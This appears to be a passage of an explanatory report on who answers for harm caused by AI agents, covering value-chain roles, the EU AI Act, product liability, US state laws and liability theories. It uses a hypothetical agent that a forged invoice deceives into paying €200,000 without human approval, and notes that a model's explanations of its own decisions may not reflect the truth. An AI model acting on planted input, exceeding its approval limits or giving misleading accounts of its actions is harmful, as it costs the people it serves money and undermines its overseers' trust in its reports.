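# Who answers for AI harm: assessing the accountability of developers, service providers, deployers and autonomous agents

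## Who makes up the AI value chain, and what accountability means

AI accountability is the effort to make the people and organisations behind an AI system answer for what it does. It draws on law, computer science and moral philosophy. Much of the difficulty is that few AI systems in use are the work of one organisation. One company trains a model, another runs it on its servers and sells access, others build products on that access, and a business or public body uses one of those products. This sequence of organisations is the AI value chain (many authors write "supply chain"). When the finished system harms somebody, each organisation can blame another. Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with little or no human approval of individual steps. They make accountability harder still, because the harmful step may be one that no person chose.

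In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills. A fraudster sends in a forged invoice, and the agent pays €200,000 from a client's account without anyone at the firm checking the payment first. One company trained the language model the agent runs on, a second hosts the model, a third built the agent software, and the accounting firm deployed it. The fraudster is the obvious person to blame but may be impossible to find, so the client will turn to the four companies.

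### The roles

The company that trained the model is the model developer, a role that also covers anyone who substantially modifies a model. The hosting company is a service provider, which runs a model or an AI application and gives others access to it, often through a programming interface (API) that lets one program send requests to another. The accounting firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to the public under its authority. The user gives the system its instructions, and here might be a bookkeeper who told the agent to clear the month's invoices. The client did none of these things but is affected by the AI's action, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this party the recipient.

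The agent software company is harder to classify. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, calls such companies integrators because they write the prompts and connect the tools and data that turn a model into a product. If the company also runs the agent on its own servers, it is a service provider too, and if it substantially retrains the model for bookkeeping, it also becomes a model developer. A company's roles depend on what it does, so it can hold several. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, likewise treats deployers who fine-tune a model (train it further, usually on their own data) as developers of what they deploy. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house from those that rely on another company's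 API and those that a supplier builds for a customer. A company that does everything in-house fills nearly every role, which makes it clear to outsiders where to send a complaint.

European law complicates the vocabulary. The EU's AI Act, the union's general regulation on AI, uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. That definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, cuts across the roles above:

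- The model developer is a provider under the AI Act, of a model.
- The agent software company is one too, of a system, and the act has a further label for it, "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into that system.
- The hosting company, which most people would call the provider, may not be a provider under the AI Act at all if it only runs another company's model under that company's name.
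- The accounting firm is a deployer in the act's terms. It would also become a provider under the AI Act if it had commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own name, even purely for its own use.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the act but did not change its definitions of provider and deployer, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. Academic usage is not settled either. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the companies that adapt a model before it reaches the user, so their "user" is what the act calls a deployer.

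Deciding who holds these roles in a real case takes judgement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to identify the providers and deployers, as the AI Act defines them, in 9,001 recorded AI incidents, and a second to repeat the work on a tenth of them. Across three runs, agreement between the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), was 0.86–0.92 for providers but only 0.66–0.84 for deployers. Public records apparently make it easier to establish who made a system than who was using it. In one case, the AI Incident Database, a public register, had listed the hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers, alongside Meta.

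### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In everyday use, the word "responsible" covers several different ideas. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it, and to face consequences.

In the payment case, liability, blame and the duty to explain can fall on different parties. The accounting firm may owe its client €200,000 under their contract even if it took every sensible precaution, so it could be liable without being to blame. An engineer at the agent software company who knew that the agent trusted any invoice with a familiar letterhead, and said nothing, deserves blame even if no court ever holds her liable. The hosting company may have done nothing wrong and still owe its customers an explanation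 of which version of the model was running that afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on compensation misses much of what is useful in the broader idea of responsibility.

The definition of accountability used here is essentially that of Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration quoted in Johnson (2014), *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, take the same view and contrast it with a looser sense of accountability as a virtue, similar to openness. They object that the looser sense easily turns accountability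 into a technical feature of the software ("accountable AI"), when it is the organisations that owe the explanation.

An assessment therefore needs a standard, evidence of the conduct, an assessor entitled to judge, and some consequence. For the accounting firm, the standard might be a rule that someone phones the supplier before the firm pays into a new bank account. The evidence would be the agent's log and the firm's phone records, the assessor might be a court or the client's auditor, and the consequence might be a refund or the loss of the client. If any one of these is missing, the others are of little use. Without the rule about new accounts, the log shows only that the agent paid an invoice, as it was bought to do. Allmendinger and colleagues stress that a company's disclosure produces accountability only if the people who receive it can impose consequences.

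### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility for it to any one of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing in 1996. As Cobbe and colleagues recount her argument, groups and organisations usually produce computer systems, which may contain components developed by others. The problem can arise even when nobody has behaved badly. Suppose the agent software came with an approval step for large payments, switched off by default, and the accounting firm never switched it on. The builder can say that it offered the safeguard, and the firm can say that it followed the builder's settings.

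Cobbe and colleagues argue that even this picture is out of date, because it still shows one organisation assembling a product and then controlling it. Companies now rent functions from other companies, and each supplier keeps running its own part. The customer's product sends a request over an API, and the supplier runs the computation on its own machines and returns a result. The supplier can change the model, rewrite the terms or withdraw the service after the customer's product is on sale, and a fault in the model passes into every application that relies on it.

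Companies also have trouble seeing the whole chain they belong to. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon". A company knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps whom those partners deal with, and often nothing further. The accounting firm knows the agent software company but may not know who hosts the model or who trained it, and the model developer probably does not know that its model is reading invoices in an accounting office. The chain may even differ from one request to the next, because the output of one service can determine which service is used next, so its full shape may become clear only after the outcome has occurred.

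A large provider in the AI value chain can lose any one customer without much trouble, but that customer may have built its whole product on the provider's service. Cobbe and colleagues argue that large providers use this position to keep control of their technology while their standard contracts disclaim legal accountability for what happens through its use. They base this argument on the structure of the industry and providers' terms, but they don't count how many chains look this way or offer a concrete remedy. Later work on agents raises similar concerns. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when software suppliers push it onto end users who lack practical control. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when two companies' technologies interact, so neither company could easily have warned of them.

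The usual advice is to share information in both directions. The NTIA wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on refinements and actual effects. Brown points out that a small company dealing directly with customers may find a fault but lack the access or ability to fix it, so it needs a way to reach the supplier who can.

People disagree about how far up the chain responsibility should go. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises a meeting in Singapore where representatives of industry, government and academia asked whether a model developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. The answer depends on how much the developer's design choices shape the finished product, and on whether anyone else can know about the flaws. A model that judges whether an invoice looks genuine seems much closer to a component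 than to a raw material.

### The responsibility gap

With many hands there are too many candidates for responsibility. A different worry is that there may be none.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. The principle works well for ordinary machines. The manual sets out what the device does in normal operation, and an operator who uses the device accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. In Matthias's example, someone who burns his house down with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

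Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. The wait is not a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and that giving up such machines was not realistic.

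A payment agent can raise the same worry without rewriting itself. Reed and colleagues describe agents as selecting the means to a goal the user sets. On that description, a bookkeeper who asks an agent to clear the invoices has not decided to pay any particular invoice.

Johnson collects several replies. Some authors reject the premise about control because societies already hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control, most obviously through strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Others argue that professional duty makes engineers answerable for dangerous products. Johnson's own reply is that people fund, build, release and buy these machines, and could do otherwise. Even if they deploy an agent that nobody can understand or control, they do not have to accept that nobody will answer for it, so any gap in responsibility would be one that people chose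 to allow.

This seems right, and Matthias partly concedes it in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but for accountability it is close to the main point. An assessor can ask why the accounting firm let an agent move €200,000 without approval, and what the agent software company knew about forged invoices when it sold the product. She will learn little by asking the firm why the agent accepted the invoice.

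Johnson's reply shows that there are people to ask, but not which of them should answer for what. The questions she would ask after an accident, about the design, the parts, the instructions and the users' conduct, bring back the problem of many hands. Strict liability settles who pays but leaves open who deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the replies work much better against the legal part of his argument.

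### Why assess an agent at all

An agent has no money to compensate the client, and a fine or prison sentence has no effect on it. Some philosophers have suggested that learning machines could still bear responsibility because they would respond to praise and blame. Johnson replies that this argument shows only that people will be inclined to treat robots as responsible.

The agent's conduct is still worth examining, mainly as evidence about the other parties. A record of the steps it chose can show whether it could check the bank details, whether it paid despite a warning, and whether the payment was within the firm's limits. A missing checking tool points to the agent software company, a disregarded warning may point to the model, and a limit of €200,000 points to the accounting firm. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent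 as the focal point of the service it coordinates and as a proxy for its designer's intent. That description is useful provided the inquiry goes on to examine the designer. An assessment can also change what the agent does next, because the firm can lower the agent's spending limit, the builder can rewrite its instructions, and the host can cut off its access to the model.

People cannot rely on the agent to give the account itself. A language model will generate a plausible explanation of its decision when asked, but Reed and colleagues caution that this explanation need not have any connection with the truth. People therefore need an audit trail complete and tamper-resistant enough to reconstruct who or what did each thing. *LAAF* pairs each actor with the records others can use to hold it to account, and the table below does something similar for the payment case.

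| Actor | What it controls | Check usually proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, the model itself, the decision to release it | Published evaluations; code audits and inspections |
| Service provider (the host) | Which model version runs, who has access, what the service logs | Continuing monitoring of the service |
| Agent software company | Prompts, tools, default permissions | Code audit of the agent software; testing before sale |
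| Deployer (the accounting firm) | The agent's task, its spending limit, when a person must approve | Review of policies, staff roles and audit trails |
| User (the bookkeeper) | The goal and the instructions | Training and supervision by the deployer |
| Agent | The steps it takes towards the goal | Monitoring of its behaviour; audit trail |

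## What statutes and regulators require of each actor

Legislators have addressed AI harm through regulation and liability law. Regulatory statutes such as the EU's AI Act set out what each organisation in the value chain must do before anything goes wrong, including writing documentation, keeping logs or appointing someone to supervise. Authorities can fine organisations that fail to comply. Liability law determines who compensates the victim afterwards, and a company that has complied fully with regulation can still owe compensation. The client who lost €200,000 to a forged invoice will care mostly about liability law, because fines go to the state.

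### Model developers under the AI Act

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on its role and on how risky the system is. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Most of the act's duties apply to the next level, high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Some other systems have lighter obligations, mainly about transparency. The Commission thinks that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the act imposes few duties on them.

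General-purpose models, which can serve many different products, have their own chapter. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a company that markets such a model to document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model. The company must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. It must also give information about the model to companies that intend to build it into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

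The duty to inform integrators matters most for the payment case. The model developer must give them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations, although it can still protect its trade secrets. The agent software company could learn from this information that the model is bad at spotting forged invoices, if the developer knows. The accounting firm has no equivalent right because it isn't building a system, and its client has none either.

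Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk under the act. If an agent runs on a smaller open model, the law may therefore not have required anyone to document that model. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to test the model adversarially, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

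These duties have applied since August 2025. The 2026 amendment did not suspend or defer them, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

The duties of a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model are less obvious. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate group from foundation model providers, integrators and deployers, but the act has no such role. Companies have to use Commission guidelines, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, to work out whether they count as the provider of a model. The guidelines set the indicative threshold for a modified model at about a third of the compute used to train the original. An agent software company that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand invoices will fall far below this threshold, so it owes none of the documentation that Article 53 requires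 of model providers, even though it may have changed how the model judges invoices.

### Providers and deployers of high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's other duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system. Articles 9 to 15 require the system to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic event logs, instructions for use, a way for people to oversee it, and adequate accuracy and security. Article 16, as reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, draw up a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, register where the act requires it, and correct faults.

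After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers and, where relevant, on how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data on interactions could matter a good deal for agents, which often deal with each other. The Commission was originally going to prescribe the form of the monitoring plan in a binding act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change gives companies flexibility but will probably make it harder for outsiders to compare their monitoring. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

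The European Commission's *Article 26* sets fewer duties for deployers. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system, make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and tell workers before using the system on them. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

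Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider's duty to keep logs has the same limit. If a third company hosts the model and holds the only record of its inputs and outputs, neither rule covers that record, and the host may have no role under the act. Whether the record is kept then depends on the host's contracts.

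Article 27 applies to fewer deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must write a fundamental rights impact assessment that covers who the system could affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how the deployer will respond if harm occurs. Under the amendment, a deployer can refer to its existing data protection assessment where the two overlap. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire template.

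Statutes establish what deployers must do, but showing what they actually do requires separate evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a consultant who helps deployers prepare, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. It advises that being able to show how people used, monitored and logged each system matters much more than being able to recite Article 26. This is one consultant's experience with companies that had at least sought help, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

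### How a customer becomes the provider

Duties can move along the value chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or anyone else takes on the provider's obligations in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract may allocate the obligations differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
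- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose the accounting firm starts using its payment agent to decide which private customers of a furniture shop may pay in instalments. Judging people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm would be the provider of a credit-scoring system and would have to arrange a conformity assessment and write technical documentation for software it did not build.

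The agent software company would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would still have to help the new provider. Under the amendment, that means handing over documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing. The European Union also added fines for breaching these duties, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

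However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors have good reason to write that into their terms, since it takes only a sentence and relieves them of the duty. The accounting firm would then have all of a provider's obligations but no right under that paragraph to the information it needs to meet them.

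Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The amendment names suppliers of AI models and excludes general-purpose models from the usual open-source exemption. This rule has no opt-out like the one for original providers. But a vendor that never meant to supply a credit-scoring system is unlikely to sign such an agreement for one small customer like the accounting firm, and the act can't give the firm the bargaining power to insist on one.

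CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the act defines. The furniture shop supports this. The provider changed because a bookkeeper gave the agent a different task, even though nobody there wrote code or signed a new contract.

### When the rules apply, and who enforces them

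The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national bodies that would assess and supervise companies were behind schedule. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments since the act's adoption and stresses that the underlying high-risk obligations remain the same.

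| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on "nudifier" systems and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
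| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is also exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards or it is for public authorities. The recitals to the amendment extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. How this applies is much less clear for an agent whose host replaces the underlying model every few months than for a physical machine, and the agent's exemption may depend on whether regulators regard a new model as a new design.

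Different authorities also supervise different parts of the value chain. The AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and keep documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. In the payment case, one company trained the model and another built the agent, so the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent. If the model developer had sold its own payment agent, the AI Office would normally have supervised both. The split in the payment case is awkward because an investigator would want to know whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

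### The payment agent falls mostly outside the act

The AI Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use, so the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect the payment case. The Act does not require anyone to log the agent's payments, have a person approve large ones or check a supplier's new bank details.

The act still imposes a few lighter duties. The model developer must inform the agent software company about the model. The agent software company and the accounting firm must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended Article 4 does not require them to guarantee any particular level. If the agent writes to suppliers, it may have to disclose that it is an AI system. The bookkeeper might have prevented the loss if she had known that forged letterheads can deceive agents, but it would be hard to argue that the act required the firm to teach her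 that.

The amendment uses the term "Agentic AI" once, in a new Annex XIV, as an example of emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. Otherwise, the act's duties apply to agents only to the extent that they apply to AI systems generally.

Under the AI Act, people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes have none of a deployer's obligations, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption is sensible, since few individuals could carry out the duties in Article 26. But it means that when someone's personal agent harms a stranger, the act imposes duties only on the companies behind the agent.

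### Software as a product

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation for harm from defective products. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* traces the EU's rules on the subject back to 1985 and describes their aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers. Member states must put the new version into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national statute.

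Liability under the directive is strict, but the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The new version counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

The directive's recitals treat the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer, which in the payment case would be the agent software company. The model is a component, and its developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective and the agent's manufacturer integrated the model or agreed to its integration. Components include "related services", which are digital services without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Running the model seems to qualify, so the directive may well cover the hosting company too. The accounting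 firm only uses the product and would normally be outside the directive, but it would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it to others.

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This handles the problem of many hands quite well for the victim. A component maker, however, has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions.

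The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they assess whether it was defective. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but this defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates still under their control. Matthias's elevator manufacturer would therefore find it much harder to argue that the machine had changed since leaving the factory. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict that defence.

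The rules on evidence matter at least as much, because a claimant rarely knows what happened inside the software. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

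The presumption about safety requirements connects the directive to the AI Act, because a manufacturer's failure to meet the act's logging or testing duties for a high-risk system could help the claimant in court. Manufacturers of systems outside the high-risk list have far fewer requirements to break.

The directive almost certainly doesn't cover the loss suffered by the accounting firm's client. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. The client is probably a company, and its loss was financial. Matthias's delayed executive would have no claim either.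 But if an agent controlling a family's heating burned their house down, the family could use all the rules described above.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, might also have helped. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The directive would have covered any loss that national law recognised, which in some countries includes purely financial loss. The client would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, and the disclosure rules would not have applied to an agent that is not high-risk.

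The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split within the majority that supports the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and said everyone would expect the charger's manufacturer to pay. She asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who had led Parliament's work on the amendment to the AI Act, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

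Neither argument quite fits the payment case. Kokalari's rulebook imposes duties and fines, but even full compliance with it would not return the €200,000. Van Sparrentak's comparison works for the burned house, which the new Product Liability Directive already covers. Under that directive, however, manufacturers of ordinary products are not liable to strangers for purely financial loss either. The withdrawal mainly left a gap for other kinds of harm, such as financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination. The debate itself has no legal effect, because only the Commission can formally propose a new directive.

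### The United States

American law on AI harm is mostly state law, and California's AB 316 deals most directly with agents. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

This rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap. If the accounting firm's client sued in California, neither the firm nor the agent software company could argue in its defense that the agent chose by itself to pay the invoice. The wording also covers the model developer. It is less clear whether it covers the hosting company, which did not develop or modify the model, because it is debatable whether running a model for other people counts as using it.

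AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new claim, so the client still has to show that each defendant owed it a duty, broke that duty and caused the loss. Defendants keep their other defences, and the statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The model developer can therefore still plead that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, though it can't plead that the agent acted autonomously. The foreseeability plea comes close to Matthias's argument in different words, and how much AB 316 changes will depend on how willing courts are to treat it as the barred defence.

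California courts are also generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses when the parties have no special relationship. The companies further up the chain probably have no contract with the accounting firm's client and can argue that they owed it no duty of care. The accounting firm has a contract with the client and owes it professional duties, so it is by far the easiest party for the client to claim against. As in Europe, this party also knows the least about how the agent works.

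The other state laws are less relevant to the payment case. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with SB 189. This narrower law is about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit, a category that does not include paying an invoice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from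 a single incident. Each state enforces its own law, and neither law gives the victim of a misdirected payment a claim of her own. The laws could still help her indirectly if a published report described the weakness that the fraudster exploited.

At the federal level, the AI AGENT Act is only a proposal, so it binds nobody.

### Guidance on agents from Britain and Singapore

Some regulators have addressed AI agents without waiting for new statutes. On 30 October 2026, the British authorities responsible for competition (CMA), financial conduct (FCA), data protection (ICO) and communications (Ofcom) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through their common forum, the DRCF. According to its web page, the statement covers the regulators' work so far and how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individuals.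 A company that launches such an agent should therefore not assume that the agent is unregulated.

The same forum, the DRCF, had examined the subject more broadly in March in a foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*. The law firm Ashurst highlights the paper's discussion of the many hands problem, which gets worse as errors pass from one agent to another. Ashurst reads it as clear that autonomy does not reduce legal accountability. AB 316 contains the same principle, but a foresight paper cannot stop a defendant from arguing the opposite in court.

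On 16 November the four regulators followed up with a letter to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He also criticises the government because, as far as he knows, it has published no position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. A mistaken benefit claim can do far more damage than a mistaken purchase, and consumer regulators are not mainly concerned with benefit claims.

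The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a week after the letter, sets out expectations for agentic products in financial services. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which is sensible because the company that builds a financial agent is often not the one that offers it to customers.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary but more practical. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, to divide responsibility clearly among their own staff and outside suppliers, and to test and monitor the agent. It also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. A transfer of €200,000 to a new bank account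 is the kind of action a person should approve. An accounting firm that followed the framework would probably have stopped the payment. The framework is not binding, but a court might still ask a firm that ignored it why it had disregarded such obvious advice.

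## Theories of who should bear the loss

AB 316 and the EU directives give the accounting firm's client no clear way to recover its €200,000, so recovery depends largely on which theory of liability a court or legislature adopts. American politics has made this choice more pressing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. The main theories differ on which company should pay and whether a company that took every reasonable precaution should have to pay at all.

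### Negligence

A company is liable in negligence if it owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects American courts to keep applying this rule. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that judges who think AI benefits society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable under current law. The victim would then have to show that somebody was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the AI agent. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

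English law starts from a similar position. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a non-binding statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, which published it in July 2026. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This test concerns the kind of act rather than the specific act. Forged invoices are an old fraud, so a company that sells a payment agent can foresee that the agent will sometimes pay one, even if nobody can predict which.

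The UKJT is more lenient when a bad actor misuses an AI, and considers liability unlikely unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have used its power to prevent the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the company to be liable. If deceiving an agent counts as misusing it, this leniency helps the model developer much more than the agent software company, whose product is made specifically to handle invoices.

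Negligence depends on a standard of reasonable care, and nobody has settled what that means for an AI agent. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without clear industry standards courts have no baseline for judging a developer. For example, it is unclear whether the agent software company should have tested its product on ten forged invoices or ten thousand. Haykel also worries about American rules on shared fault. In four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. The client did nothing wrong, but if the accounting firm repaid the client and then sued the software company, the firm could lose under this rule because it let the agent pay without approval.

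Courts have some ways around these problems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A €200,000 transfer to an unknown account might support a similar inference. Haykel proposes shifting the burden of proof to the developer once a claimant shows that the harm came from an agent's departure from industry best practice. The developer would then have to prove that it had complied or had taken reasonable safeguards. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *Position* that existing technical research can help identify which harms are foreseeable and which precautions are reasonable. The standard of care will probably become clearer as courts decide more cases, but this won't help the first victims much.

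### Strict liability for developers

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) makes an economic case for strict liability in highly complex applications such as autonomous vehicles. He treats all the companies further up the supply chain as one "developer", so his argument covers both the agent software company and the model developer. Developers can't fully inform buyers of an agent's risks when they can't fully predict its behavior. If buyers did understand the risks, they could choose a safer product or rely on the agent less, and developers would need little extra incentive to make it safe.

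The argument is stronger when the victim never chose to use AI, such as a cyclist hit by an autonomous car or the accounting firm's client. Strict liability also affects how much risky activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to consider whether it is selling too many agents. Renee Henson, whom Herbosch cites, would extend the American rule for abnormally dangerous activities to AI.

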